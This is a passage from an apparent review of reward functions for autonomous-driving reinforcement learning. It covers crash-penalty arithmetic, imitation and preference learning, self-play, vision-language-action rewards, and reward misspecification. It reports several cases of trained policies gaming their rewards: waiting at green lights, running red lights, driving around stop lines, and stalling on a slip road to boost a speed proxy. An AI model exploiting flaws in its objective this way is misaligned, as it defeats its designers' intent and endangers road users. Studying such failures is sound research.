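Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. With γ = 1, driving 10 metres closer earns 10 points and driving 10 metres away loses 10, so a car can't collect points by circling. If every ending, including a crash or running out of time, has the same potential, the hints add up to the same total for every drive from a given start. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards discussed such a guarantee.

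Shaping can still improve learning. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added a graded measure of risk to the reward. In the densest simulated traffic, the collision rate fell to 38.8 per cent, from about 62 per cent with two simpler rewards. This is a large improvement, but the rate is still far too high for a usable car.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRL* that the benefit depends on how training is set up. They compared Roach, an established shaped reward that favours a desired speed, position and heading, with a simple reward for the share of the route completed. They tested both in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and scored the driving out of 100.

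| Reward | Score with 256 samples per update | Score with 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (shaped) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (simple) | 21 | 38 |

With larger updates, training with the Roach reward got stuck on a policy that didn't drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car could still earn points for its position and heading. Training with the simple reward kept improving the policy as it scaled, reaching a score of 64 after 300 million samples. A planner built from handwritten rules scored higher, at 73, but it had extra information about each test scenario.

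### A crashed car or a parked one

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that any suitable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car.

The reward published with CARLA in 2017 gets this wrong. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points if the car is entirely in the other lane and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, 0.00002 for total collision damage. A car that reaches 60 km/h on a 1 km route, leaves its lane and crashes halfway scores:

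500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

A car that stays parked scores 0. The penalty for damage in a crash cancels out a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash also forfeits the points for the rest of the route, so a car that can drive safely still scores better by avoiding one. But even if it can't drive safely, it scores better by setting off than by staying parked.

*Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a reward that ranks outcomes in the wrong order. The collision penalty is 20 points or half of what the car has earned so far, whichever is smaller, so a car that crashes keeps at least half its points.

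### The indifference test

A reward can rank the crash below the parked car and still accept far too many crashes. The third check finds the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score, where G is the total reward for a drive:

G_parked = p · G_success + (1 − p) · G_crash

Solving for p gives:

p = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash)

Suppose that a 1 km trip earns 100 for success, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. Then p is 100/200, or 0.5. At that rate there is one successful trip for every crash. The car covers 1 km on the successful trip and half a kilometre before the crash:

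distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = (1 + 0.5) × 1 km = 1.5 km

Driving scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 1.5 km.

The two rewards that passed the second check did little better. The stricter one, from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, deducts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. On a 40-metre trip, success scores −31, standing still until the time limit scores −120 and a crash scores about −2,342. (The appendix gives −515.71 for the crash, but its break-even probability of success, p = 0.9617, fits the larger penalty.) Under this reward, driving and standing still have the same expected score when the car crashes once per 1.02 km. The other reward breaks even at one crash per 0.11 km.

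Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk 16- to 17-year-old crashes about once every 2,000 km, or about 2,000 times less often than the LeTS-Drive reward would allow. Enforcing even that standard on the invented 1 km trip would require a crash score of about −200,000 instead of −100.

The distances are approximate because they depend on assumptions about speed and trip length. They also describe how often a reward allows crashes, and a car trained on it may crash far less often. But the gap is so large that better assumptions would probably not close it.

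### Why researchers keep crash penalties small

Large crash penalties can stop a car from learning to drive. Suppose a car that is still learning crashes on one trip in ten, and each crash scores −200,000. It averages about −19,900 per trip, while a parked car scores 0. Staying parked scores higher, so training teaches the car to do that, and it gets no more driving practice.

Later papers report versions of this problem. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a reward that consists only of a collision penalty, so the best strategy is often to stay still. With another reward, large safety penalties led to comfortable but often overly cautious driving. Jaeger and colleagues say that the penalty at the end of a failed drive must be small enough not to punish a policy for starting to drive early in training.

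Knox and colleagues reply that training can begin with an already reasonably good driver. Alternatively, designers can start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the car improves. In the example, driving scores higher than parking while the penalty is below 100 × (1 − c)/c, where c is the share of trips that end in a crash. The limit is 900 at one crash in 10 trips, 9,900 at one in 100 and 99,900 at one in 1,000.

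According to this reply, the penalty needs to be small only while the car is learning, so learning does not justify keeping it small permanently. But Knox and colleagues did not test this idea, and they list a demonstration of it as future work.

Changing reward weights during training doesn't guarantee that safety gains importance. *CORAL* (2026) adjusts its weights in stages, multiplying the bonus for reaching the goal by 1 + 0.4k at stage k. Its formula for the crash penalty shows no such factor. Unless the penalty also grows, a crash counts for less relative to arriving as training proceeds, the opposite of what Knox and colleagues proposed.

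### Loopholes, missing terms and double counting

Loopholes in a reward are hard to find in advance because designers have to imagine the behaviour that would exploit them. Once a trained car does something odd, they can remove only that behaviour from a recording of the drive and use the reward to score both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole. Jaeger and colleagues found one in the Roach reward: some cars trained with it waited at green lights because standing at the next red light would earn points.

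Leaving a term out of the reward gives it a weight of zero. If the reward includes progress but not passenger experience, the car has no incentive to avoid harsh braking. Each term must also be defined, which is difficult even for progress. Suppose one taxi always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50 per cent of the route, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Legal compliance is even harder to define, because fines, time in court and imprisonment come in different units and none of them covers the harm to other people.

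Designers can also count an outcome twice, as when a collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both include damage to the car. Scraping a bollard would then count twice, while injuring a pedestrian without denting the car would count once. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other property and repairs, then keeping only one term for repairs.

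### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues started with a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. The resulting weights may suit only the simulator, learning algorithm and length of training that the team used. They also bias comparisons between algorithms in favour of the one used for tuning.

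Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of tuning. Designers may adjust shaping rewards kept separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward if watching the car changes their view of what they want. Any other tuning of the reward to get better results changes the problem to fit the solution.

Recent papers still set these weights by hand. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses 2 points for obeying traffic rules, 10 for unsafe behaviour and 50 for severe violations, chosen "after empirical fine-tuning". *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) chose its speed and collision constants heuristically. Neither description gives the crash rate that would be acceptable under its weights.

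Designers can also choose the weights after training. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained one network on many random combinations of ten weights, with the weights as an input. They could then set the weights to get an aggressive, normal or cautious driver. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also varies the weights during training and fixes them for use. This makes it much easier to see what each weighting does, but someone must still pick one, and the checks apply to that choice.

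### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

Newer reward functions still include many shaping terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists terms for heading alignment and steering smoothness, and *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the lane centre.

The CaRL reward largely avoids this problem. It also limits loopholes, since a car cannot earn more than 100 points on a route. But it fails the second check. A collision deducts 1 point, so a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0.

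Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that the best possible score comes from completing the route without an infraction. This is a reasonable defence when a safe way forward exists. If the car can wait for a gap and then finish the route, waiting scores higher than crashing. The penalty matters when every way forward carries some risk. Suppose the car is halfway, and can either stop for good with 50 points or continue with a crash probability of c. At worst it crashes immediately and ends with 49. Continuing scores higher when:

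100(1 − c) + 49c > 50

This holds for any c below 98 per cent. On a 1 km route, the deduction would have to be about 200,000 points to break even at one crash per 2,000 km. But CaRL had far fewer collisions than Roach in the tests, so a poor result on this check doesn't mean that a car will drive recklessly in the scenes it was trained on.

Four other papers give enough values to compare the penalty for a crash with the reward for progress. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) varies the crash penalty at random to simulate a diverse mix of drivers, so the table uses the harshest setting. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) is about adjustable driving styles. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) has separate penalties for hitting vehicles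 and people, and *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains cars on fixed routes in CARLA.

| Reward | Crash penalty | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 1 | 1 per cent of the route |
| Sisask | 2 at 10 m/s | 8 waypoints |
| *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* | 5 before adjustment for acceleration | 20 waypoints |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* | 10 for a vehicle, 15 for a pedestrian or cyclist | 40 or 60 per cent of the bonus for arriving |
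| *Dreaming Across Towns* | 500 | 2.5 bonuses for arriving, or 100 time steps at a standstill |

Counting only the final bonus of 25 and the collision penalties, the *Ethics-Aware* reward breaks even when the probability p of finishing without a collision is 10/35 (0.29) for collisions with vehicles and 15/40 (0.375) for collisions with people. Both values correspond to about one crash per trip length. The reward's speed, progress and jerk terms would change these figures.

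The standstill figure for *Dreaming Across Towns* comes from a penalty on any departure from a target speed of 5, so a stationary car loses at least 5 points at every step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a car that stops for ten seconds to let someone cross loses as many points as it would for hitting them. The drive ends if the car stays slow for too long, which limits the total penalty but doesn't make stopping a better choice.

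Two reward functions from 2026 correctly score a crash below staying parked. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one network with a simple reward for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal. It gives no reward for partial progress, so a crash halfway earns only the penalty. They acknowledge that it also has no term for comfort. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision replaces the entire reward for a 3.2-second stretch of driving with −5, so progress before the crash earns nothing.

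Ranking outcomes correctly doesn't ensure a sensible risk tolerance. *Beyond Policy Support* adds up rewards over 32 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. If a perfect step is worth 1 point, 32 perfect steps are worth about 27.5. Over those 32 steps alone, driving scores higher than standing still unless the chance of a crash exceeds 85 per cent. The method adds other penalties during training, which may make the car more careful than this reward alone would.

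*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't manually check a reward for every unwanted behaviour in a task as complex as driving, and calls for automatic validation. This is a fair criticism of the search for loopholes, but it doesn't apply to the crash and parking test, which takes a few lines of arithmetic once the values are published.

### Whose interests count

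In the crosswalk example, the passenger is delayed, while the pedestrian bears most of the risk. The weight w therefore also determines how much one person's delay counts against another person's safety. Only the passenger is a customer, and a company that tuned w using passenger ratings would get no feedback from pedestrians who were nearly hit.

Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could write different rewards for different places, or give a single system information about local preferences. Neither option settles how much each group should count. Few people, if asked directly, would choose the ratios in the *Ethics-Aware* reward, which penalizes a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist one and a half times as heavily as one with a vehicle, and no more heavily than leaving the road.

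More caution isn't necessarily fairer to everyone. Distelzweig and colleagues tested five planners in traffic made up of either cautious or aggressive cars, and all five scored lower among the cautious cars. Slow cars blocking the way may explain the difference, because planners score zero if they don't reach their goal.

### Pricing outcomes in money

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money. The planner would then maximise the expected net gain to everyone affected, and designers could look for evidence of what each outcome is worth instead of adjusting weights by intuition.

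Governments already put prices on some outcomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from the $11.6 million for 2020 that Knox and colleagues cited. The US Coast Guard explains that a value of $13.2 million reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks, or demand for accepting them, such as $132 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. It is not the price of a particular person's life. Officials also price delay, and the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel.

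These prices give a rough value of w for the crosswalk. If an hour of delay costs $20 and one collision in ten is fatal, a collision costs an average of $1.42 million, ignoring injuries. This equals about 256 million seconds of delay, more than 2,500 times the highest weight in the example.

The department adjusts its figure for incomes as well as prices. If a company adjusted its figure for the incomes in each neighbourhood, its cars would take greater risks around poorer people. Adding up gains and losses also hides who gains and who loses, because a saving for passengers can cancel out an uncompensated risk to a pedestrian. The Coast Guard warns its economists that such figures are not meant to be the sole basis for deciding whether a regulation is justified.

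Official prices can also change for reasons that have little to do with driving. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued the lives of people under 18 at twice those of adults. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, partly because of the litigation risk. In a planner using those figures, the value of a child's life would have halved that month.

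A realistic collision weight also requires much more precise predictions. At w = 256 million, a collision risk of 1 in 100 million carries a penalty of 2.6 seconds, about the same as slowing down in the crosswalk example. The planner would need to distinguish risks of that size to decide whether to slow. The learned predictors described earlier return six possible futures for each person, which is far too coarse for events this rare.

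## Learning driving objectives from people

Although governments publish a price for an hour of delay, there is no published price for cutting in front of a cyclist. Engineers can instead estimate an objective from how people drive or what they say about driving. The table lists three ways to do this, along with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward from another source.

| Route | Data | What training maximises | What stands in for good driving |
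|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Recorded driving | Probability of the recorded actions | What drivers did |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded driving and a list of features | Probability of the recorded trajectories under a fitted reward | What drivers seem to have valued |
| Preference learning | People's choices between trajectories | Probability of those choices under a fitted reward | What raters prefer |
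| Reinforcement learning | Driving in a simulator | Total reward | Whatever the designers wrote |

### Copying recorded drivers

The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, trains a network to give a high probability to whatever the recorded driver did:

maximise Σ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the driver's steering and acceleration, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network assigns to a in that situation. Nobody has to define good driving, and the network can learn habits that are hard to write down, such as how far to edge out at a blind junction.

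The network learns bad habits in the same way. Suppose 60 of 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign. The network scores best by assigning a 60 per cent probability to rolling through. If the car always takes the most probable action, it rolls through every time and so drives worse than the average driver. The same can happen with speeding.

Dangerous moments are rare in recordings. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual and demanding situations. Automatic filters found 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or roughly 0.03 per cent of all the driving. A training loss that counts every mile equally gives these situations almost no weight.

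Recordings also contain few examples of recovery from mistakes. A good driver seldom drifts half a metre towards the kerb, so a network that makes this error is in a situation its data barely covers, and its next action is likely to be worse. PDM-Open's small errors accumulated in this way until it left the road.

A network can also learn the wrong reason for an action, an error researchers call causal confusion. Suppose that in 95 of every 100 moments when a driver is braking, she was already braking a tenth of a second earlier. A network that receives the car's recent speeds can get those 95 right by braking whenever the car is already slowing, but it then misses the five moments when braking begins, including the one when a pedestrian steps out. Its average error is small even though it has learned a correlate of braking instead of the cause. Xu and colleagues cite research on nuScenes,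 a widely used driving dataset, in which extrapolating the car's past motion performed well without camera images.

### Inferring a reward from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would make the recorded driving likely. Sadigh used it to model human drivers, but engineers can also give the fitted reward to the car. In the maximum-entropy version, the probability of a trajectory τ rises exponentially with its reward:

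P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′)), with R(τ) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(τ)

The first sum runs over all trajectories the driver could have taken. The model is the exponential choice model from pedestrian prediction, applied to whole trajectories. Training adjusts the weights wᵢ to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. With those weights, the average of each feature fᵢ under the model equals its average in the recordings.

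For example, suppose drivers approach a crosswalk where someone is waiting. The two features are the seconds lost and the car's speed as it passes the person, in units of 10 km/h. The last two columns contain invented recordings of two groups of drivers.

| Trajectory | Seconds lost | Speed past her (10 km/h) | Ordinary drivers | Careful drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 4 | 40% | 20% |
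| Slow down | 2 | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| Stop | 6 | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| **Fitted weight per second lost** | | | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| **Fitted weight per 10 km/h** | | | −0.35 | −0.69 |

Both groups give delay the same weight, but the careful drivers give speed twice as much weight as the ordinary drivers do. With the ordinary drivers' weights, keeping speed and slowing down both have a reward of −1.39, and stopping has a reward of −2.08. A planner that maximises this reward never stops for her, although a fifth of those drivers did. With the careful drivers' weights, slowing down and stopping tie for the highest reward at −2.08, so the planner never passes her at full speed.

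The method treats every recorded action as a deliberate choice. If a driver passes a pedestrian at 40 km/h because he didn't see her, that counts as evidence that drivers don't mind passing pedestrians at that speed. Designers also still write the list of features, and the method can't learn a concern that is missing from it.

Recordings of ordinary driving also provide the least information about the weight that matters most for safety, the penalty for a crash. If none of the recorded drives ends in a crash, every very large penalty fits the data about equally well, so the final value depends on technical settings in the fitting procedure.

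### Learning from comparisons

In preference learning, people see two trajectories and choose the better one. The usual model comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Training adjusts the reward R until the choices that people made are as probable as possible. If a share p of raters prefer A, the fitted difference in reward is:

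R(A) − R(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of raters' preferences reflect how many people agree, which is a poor proxy for how much the difference matters. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer a ride without a certain jolt and 99 per cent prefer a ride without a crash. Using the log-odds as penalties gives ln(4), or 1.39, for the jolt and ln(99), or 4.60, for the crash. If rewards add up over a drive, a planner that maximises total reward would choose one crash over four jolts.

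Choices between a certain delay and a small chance of a crash would reveal more about severity, but raters can't see a one-in-a-million risk in a clip. A clip of a few seconds also ends too early to show some consequences. For example, the car might let a pedestrian cross, and a driver in the next lane might then fail to stop.

### Waymo's early mix of imitation and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives a car practice in situations that the recordings barely cover. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined it with imitation using over 100,000 miles of driving from San Francisco, in what they believed was the first such use of large amounts of real driving data. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises a weighted sum:

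E[Σ γᵗ R] + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

The first part is the expected reward over time, with a discount factor γ, and the second is behavioural cloning. The weight λ sets the balance, and Lu and colleagues chose it by trial. Their reward has only two terms:

R = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance in metres beyond the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. "Clip" keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle scores −0.6, and a car 0.5 metres inside the road edge scores −0.5. Contact scores −1 at any speed, so a scrape at walking pace gets the same penalty as a crash at 50 km/h.

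The researchers split the driving into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated which would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again. The table shows results for networks trained on the most difficult 10 per cent of segments. A segment counts as a failure if the car collided or left the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to human driver |
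|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation inside a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38 per cent less often than the better imitation method. Across all segments, it had no advantage over that method and made less progress. Much of the shortfall in progress is due to the reward, which has no term for progress and gives a car standing still on a clear road the maximum score of zero. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car drove significantly further without a major loss of safety, but a large reward made it less safe.

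They also sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures, another road user hit the car after it departed from the recorded driving, compared with 6 for simulator-based imitation. Some of these collisions are artefacts, because the other road users replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. But a car that slows unexpectedly in a junction can also be hit from behind on a real road.

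### Self-play

In self-play, copies of one network control all the moving road users in a simulator and improve by driving among one another. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a network at Apple on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human driving data. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

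People still wrote the reward. It has nine terms:

- a bonus for reaching waypoints and the final goal
- a penalty for collisions, larger at high speed
- a penalty for leaving the road
- a penalty for exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk
- a term for staying centred in the lane and aligned with it
- a bonus for forward speed
- a penalty for reversing
- a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light
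- a small penalty for every time step, except when the car is stationary

Each simulated driver has its own random weights, which the others can't see, so the network has to handle drivers who run red lights or drive the wrong way down a street.

With weights that favour safety, the simulated cars drove over 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite for reference the US rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, but the figures aren't comparable because all the other road users in the simulation were copies of the same network with similarly cautious weights. A better test used 44,097 scenes from recorded Waymo traffic, in which the car had 187 collisions. The researchers judged that only five of these collisions were both avoidable and the network's fault. Both tests were simulated and left out most of the difficulties of perception.

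The researchers also had to prevent a reward hack. Later rewards count less, so a long wait at a red light reduces the value of reaching the goal, and if the wait is long enough, running the light has a higher value than waiting. They limited red lights to ten seconds during training, and the network then handled longer ones in tests. The flaw is still in the reward, however, so further training with realistic lights could bring the behaviour back.

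Sisask found another hack while training smaller networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The reward covered waypoints, collisions, road edges, red lights, acceleration above 3 m/s², lane position, heading and continued movement. Cars lost points for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the lines spanned only the lanes entering a junction, so some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through on red without a penalty. This explained about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because the test simulator defined a violation differently.

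The reward also had no term for giving way to pedestrians. In 64 test scenes with someone waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39 per cent. When the person was already walking, it stopped in only 14 per cent, passed behind them in 71 per cent and cut across in front of them in 15 per cent. The reward did not penalize passing close behind someone at speed, because that avoids a collision, although few pedestrians would consider it giving way.

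Researchers can respond by adding more terms or by adding human data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, kept the reward to 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. With so simple a reward, a car might learn to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. To discourage this, they first trained a cloned network on a small amount of recorded driving. During self-play, they then penalised the new network for straying from the clone:

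loss = L_RL + λ · D_KL(clone ‖ network)

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and D_KL measures how much the two networks' action probabilities differ. The researchers tested the results in 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic.

| Training | Driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then closed-loop training | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
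| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with a clone | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with a clone | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often. The share of scenes it completed without any failure barely changed, from 96.7 to 96.8 per cent. The car mainly improved in how it behaved around others. For example, it waited where the self-play car had squeezed through a narrow gap. *SPACeR* (2025) also ties self-play to a model of human driving, but uses a much larger model, because cars that only maximise a reward may behave unpredictably around people.

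### Rewards for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a network, usually built on a language model, that receives camera images and writes out its reasoning followed by the points of a trajectory. Developers first train it on examples and then often improve it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model produces several answers for the same scene, and each answer's reward r becomes an advantage A:

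A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. *FIRE-VLA* (2026) uses a reward that depends only on the recorded drive, where D² is the mean squared distance from it at six points over three seconds:

r = 1 / (1 + D²)

Suppose four answers are off by 1, 2, 2 and 3 metres at every point. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and their advantages are 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. If all four rewards were a tenth as large, the advantages would be the same, so training pushes the model just as strongly towards the best of the four plans even when all of them are terrible. *FIRE-VLA* raises this problem and adds corrective information for scenes where every answer fails.

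*FocusDrive* (2026), *LaST-VLA* (2026), *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) and *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) use different combinations, as the table shows. PDMS, the Predictive Driver Model Score, is a benchmark formula that combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress.

| Paper | Reward terms |
|---|---|
| *FocusDrive* | PDMS |
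| *LaST-VLA* | PDMS, output format, closeness to the recorded endpoint |
| *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* | Output format, short-term prediction, generated image, choice of manoeuvre, trajectory |
| *More Than Meets the Eye?* | Location error, velocity error, output format |
| *FIRE-VLA* | Closeness to the recorded trajectory |

The last two rewards have no collision term. They train the model to imitate through reinforcement learning and, like PDM-Open's training loss, measure the size of an error but not its consequences. PDMS at least penalises crashes, but a model trained on a benchmark's formula also learns the formula's flaws.

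### Human ratings as a reward

Xu and colleagues collected human judgements that can replace the single recording. Their dataset contains 4,021 rare scenes of 20 seconds each, and Waymo released ratings for the 479 scenes in its validation set. For each scene, a model proposed trajectories for the next five seconds, and trained raters picked three and scored them from 0 to 10. Starting from 10, the raters deducted 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more when several faults coincided. Without that extra deduction, a near miss loses as many points as unnecessary braking and hesitation combined.

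To score a new plan, the formula compares it with each rated trajectory after three and five seconds:

score = s · 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score, and m is the plan's distance from the rated trajectory divided by the permitted tolerance. The plan's final score is the best of its three results, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4. If the rated trajectory starts at 40 km/h or more, the tolerance after five seconds is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres along the road. A plan could therefore stop seven metres beyond the best-rated trajectory, on a crosswalk instead of in front of it, and still get full marks. Because of the minimum of 4, a harmless but unusual manoeuvre that matches none of the three trajectories can score the same as a crash.

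Xu and colleagues compared three vision-language-action models on this score:

| Model | Reward in reinforcement learning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Rater score | 7.99 |
| HMVLM | None | 7.74 |
| AutoVLA | Average displacement error | 7.56 |

They credit Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to its reward. This is plausible, but the models also differed in training data and prompts, and Poutine had the advantage of being trained on the same measure used to rank it. Sun and colleagues' annotators found that most of Poutine's plans for unusual scenes added a danger, so a high rater score is weak evidence of safety.

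### Whose driving should the car learn?

The "human driving" in a dataset may be atypical or partly autonomous. Xu and colleagues' recordings mix manual and autonomous driving, so a network trained on them partly copies an earlier planner and its objective. Cornelisse and colleagues used only the recording car's trajectory from each scene because it is usually the highest-quality one.

The average driver is a sensible model for conventions, such as who goes first at a four-way stop, because conventions work only if everyone follows the same ones. But the average driver also speeds, and passengers and regulators may hold an autonomous car to a higher standard.

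Developers could copy only careful drivers, as in the crosswalk example. But careful drivers get into fewer emergencies, so their recordings contain even fewer examples of how to handle one. What counts as careful also depends on the driver's abilities. A car with sensors on all sides may not need to hesitate where a person has to look over her shoulder, but it may need to leave more room for a pedestrian whose glance it can't interpret. It seems safer to learn conventions from ordinary drivers and set the limits on risk separately.

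When people are asked how a car should drive, their answers may depend on whether they are inside it. Someone who likes Waymo's more assertive driving as a passenger may be startled by it on foot, as Marc Schreiber was. Xu and colleagues' raters judge from camera images and labelled maps rather than as passengers or pedestrians, and none of their five criteria covers how the driving feels to someone on foot.

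The mix of raters can change which behaviour the learned reward favours. Suppose that 70 per cent of passengers prefer a car that keeps rolling slowly while someone crosses, and 90 per cent of pedestrians prefer one that stops. If passengers supply 80 per cent of the answers, 58 per cent of all answers favour rolling, and a reward fitted to them ranks rolling higher. If each group supplies half, only 40 per cent favour rolling, and the reward ranks stopping higher. A taxi company can easily collect ratings from passengers through its app, but it has to recruit pedestrians separately.

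## What a planner does when its objective is wrong, and how that can be corrected

A reward function can be wrong whether engineers write it by hand or fit it to people's choices. On a real road, nobody can measure how far the function departs from the intended objective. In a simulation, researchers can choose one formula, called the true reward, to stand for that objective. They then train a car on a different formula, the proxy reward, and score its driving on both.

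### The car that never merges

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In the traffic simulator, Flow, the human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula that PDM-Closed also uses. A trained policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, controls the autonomous cars. It sets each car's acceleration based on the positions and speeds of that car and the vehicles directly ahead and behind.

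In the best-known scene, cars on a slip road merge onto a motorway. The true reward favours short average journey times and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces journey time with average speed, which seems harmless because faster traffic usually arrives sooner. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks avoided this slowdown by keeping the autonomous car stopped on the slip road.

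An example with invented numbers shows why this scores higher on the planner's objective. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is on the slip road, each with 1 km to go. If the car on the slip road merges, all 21 drive at 27 m/s. If it stays put, the other 20 drive at 30 m/s.

| Behaviour | Average speed (proxy) | Average journey time (true objective) |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | 27.0 m/s | 37 s |
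| Car waits on the slip road for five minutes | 28.6 m/s | At least 46 s |

Stopping one car lowers the total speed by at most that car's 27 m/s, and the other 20 cars together gain more than that. But the stopped car's journey time grows for as long as it waits.

Pan and colleagues tested four flawed versions of the traffic reward:

| Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change abrupt? |
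|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Five of the nine proxies tested across the four settings led to a lower true reward. In four of those five cases the drop was abrupt, and a new kind of behaviour appeared once the network passed a certain size. But a flawed proxy doesn't always cause harm. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks were better at this, and they also scored more points in the ordinary game.

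Pan and colleagues also varied capability in ways other than network size. In traffic, they changed how finely the policy could adjust acceleration. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training with a different proxy at first improved both rewards and then lowered the true one.

An engineer who replaces a planner's network with a more capable one therefore can't assume that the old test results still apply, even if the reward hasn't changed. The abrupt cases are the most worrying because the smaller networks' behavior gave little warning of them. But these networks were all very small by current standards, and the size at which a simulated car stopped merging doesn't predict when a commercial planner would do something similar.

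### A definition based on correlation

A proxy can fail even when it is strongly correlated with the true reward. In most of Pan and colleagues' cases, the correlation was strong and positive, including some in which the true reward collapsed. The exception was average speed in the merging scene, which had a negative correlation. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over whole drives by policies at an early stage of training and at their highest proxy reward.

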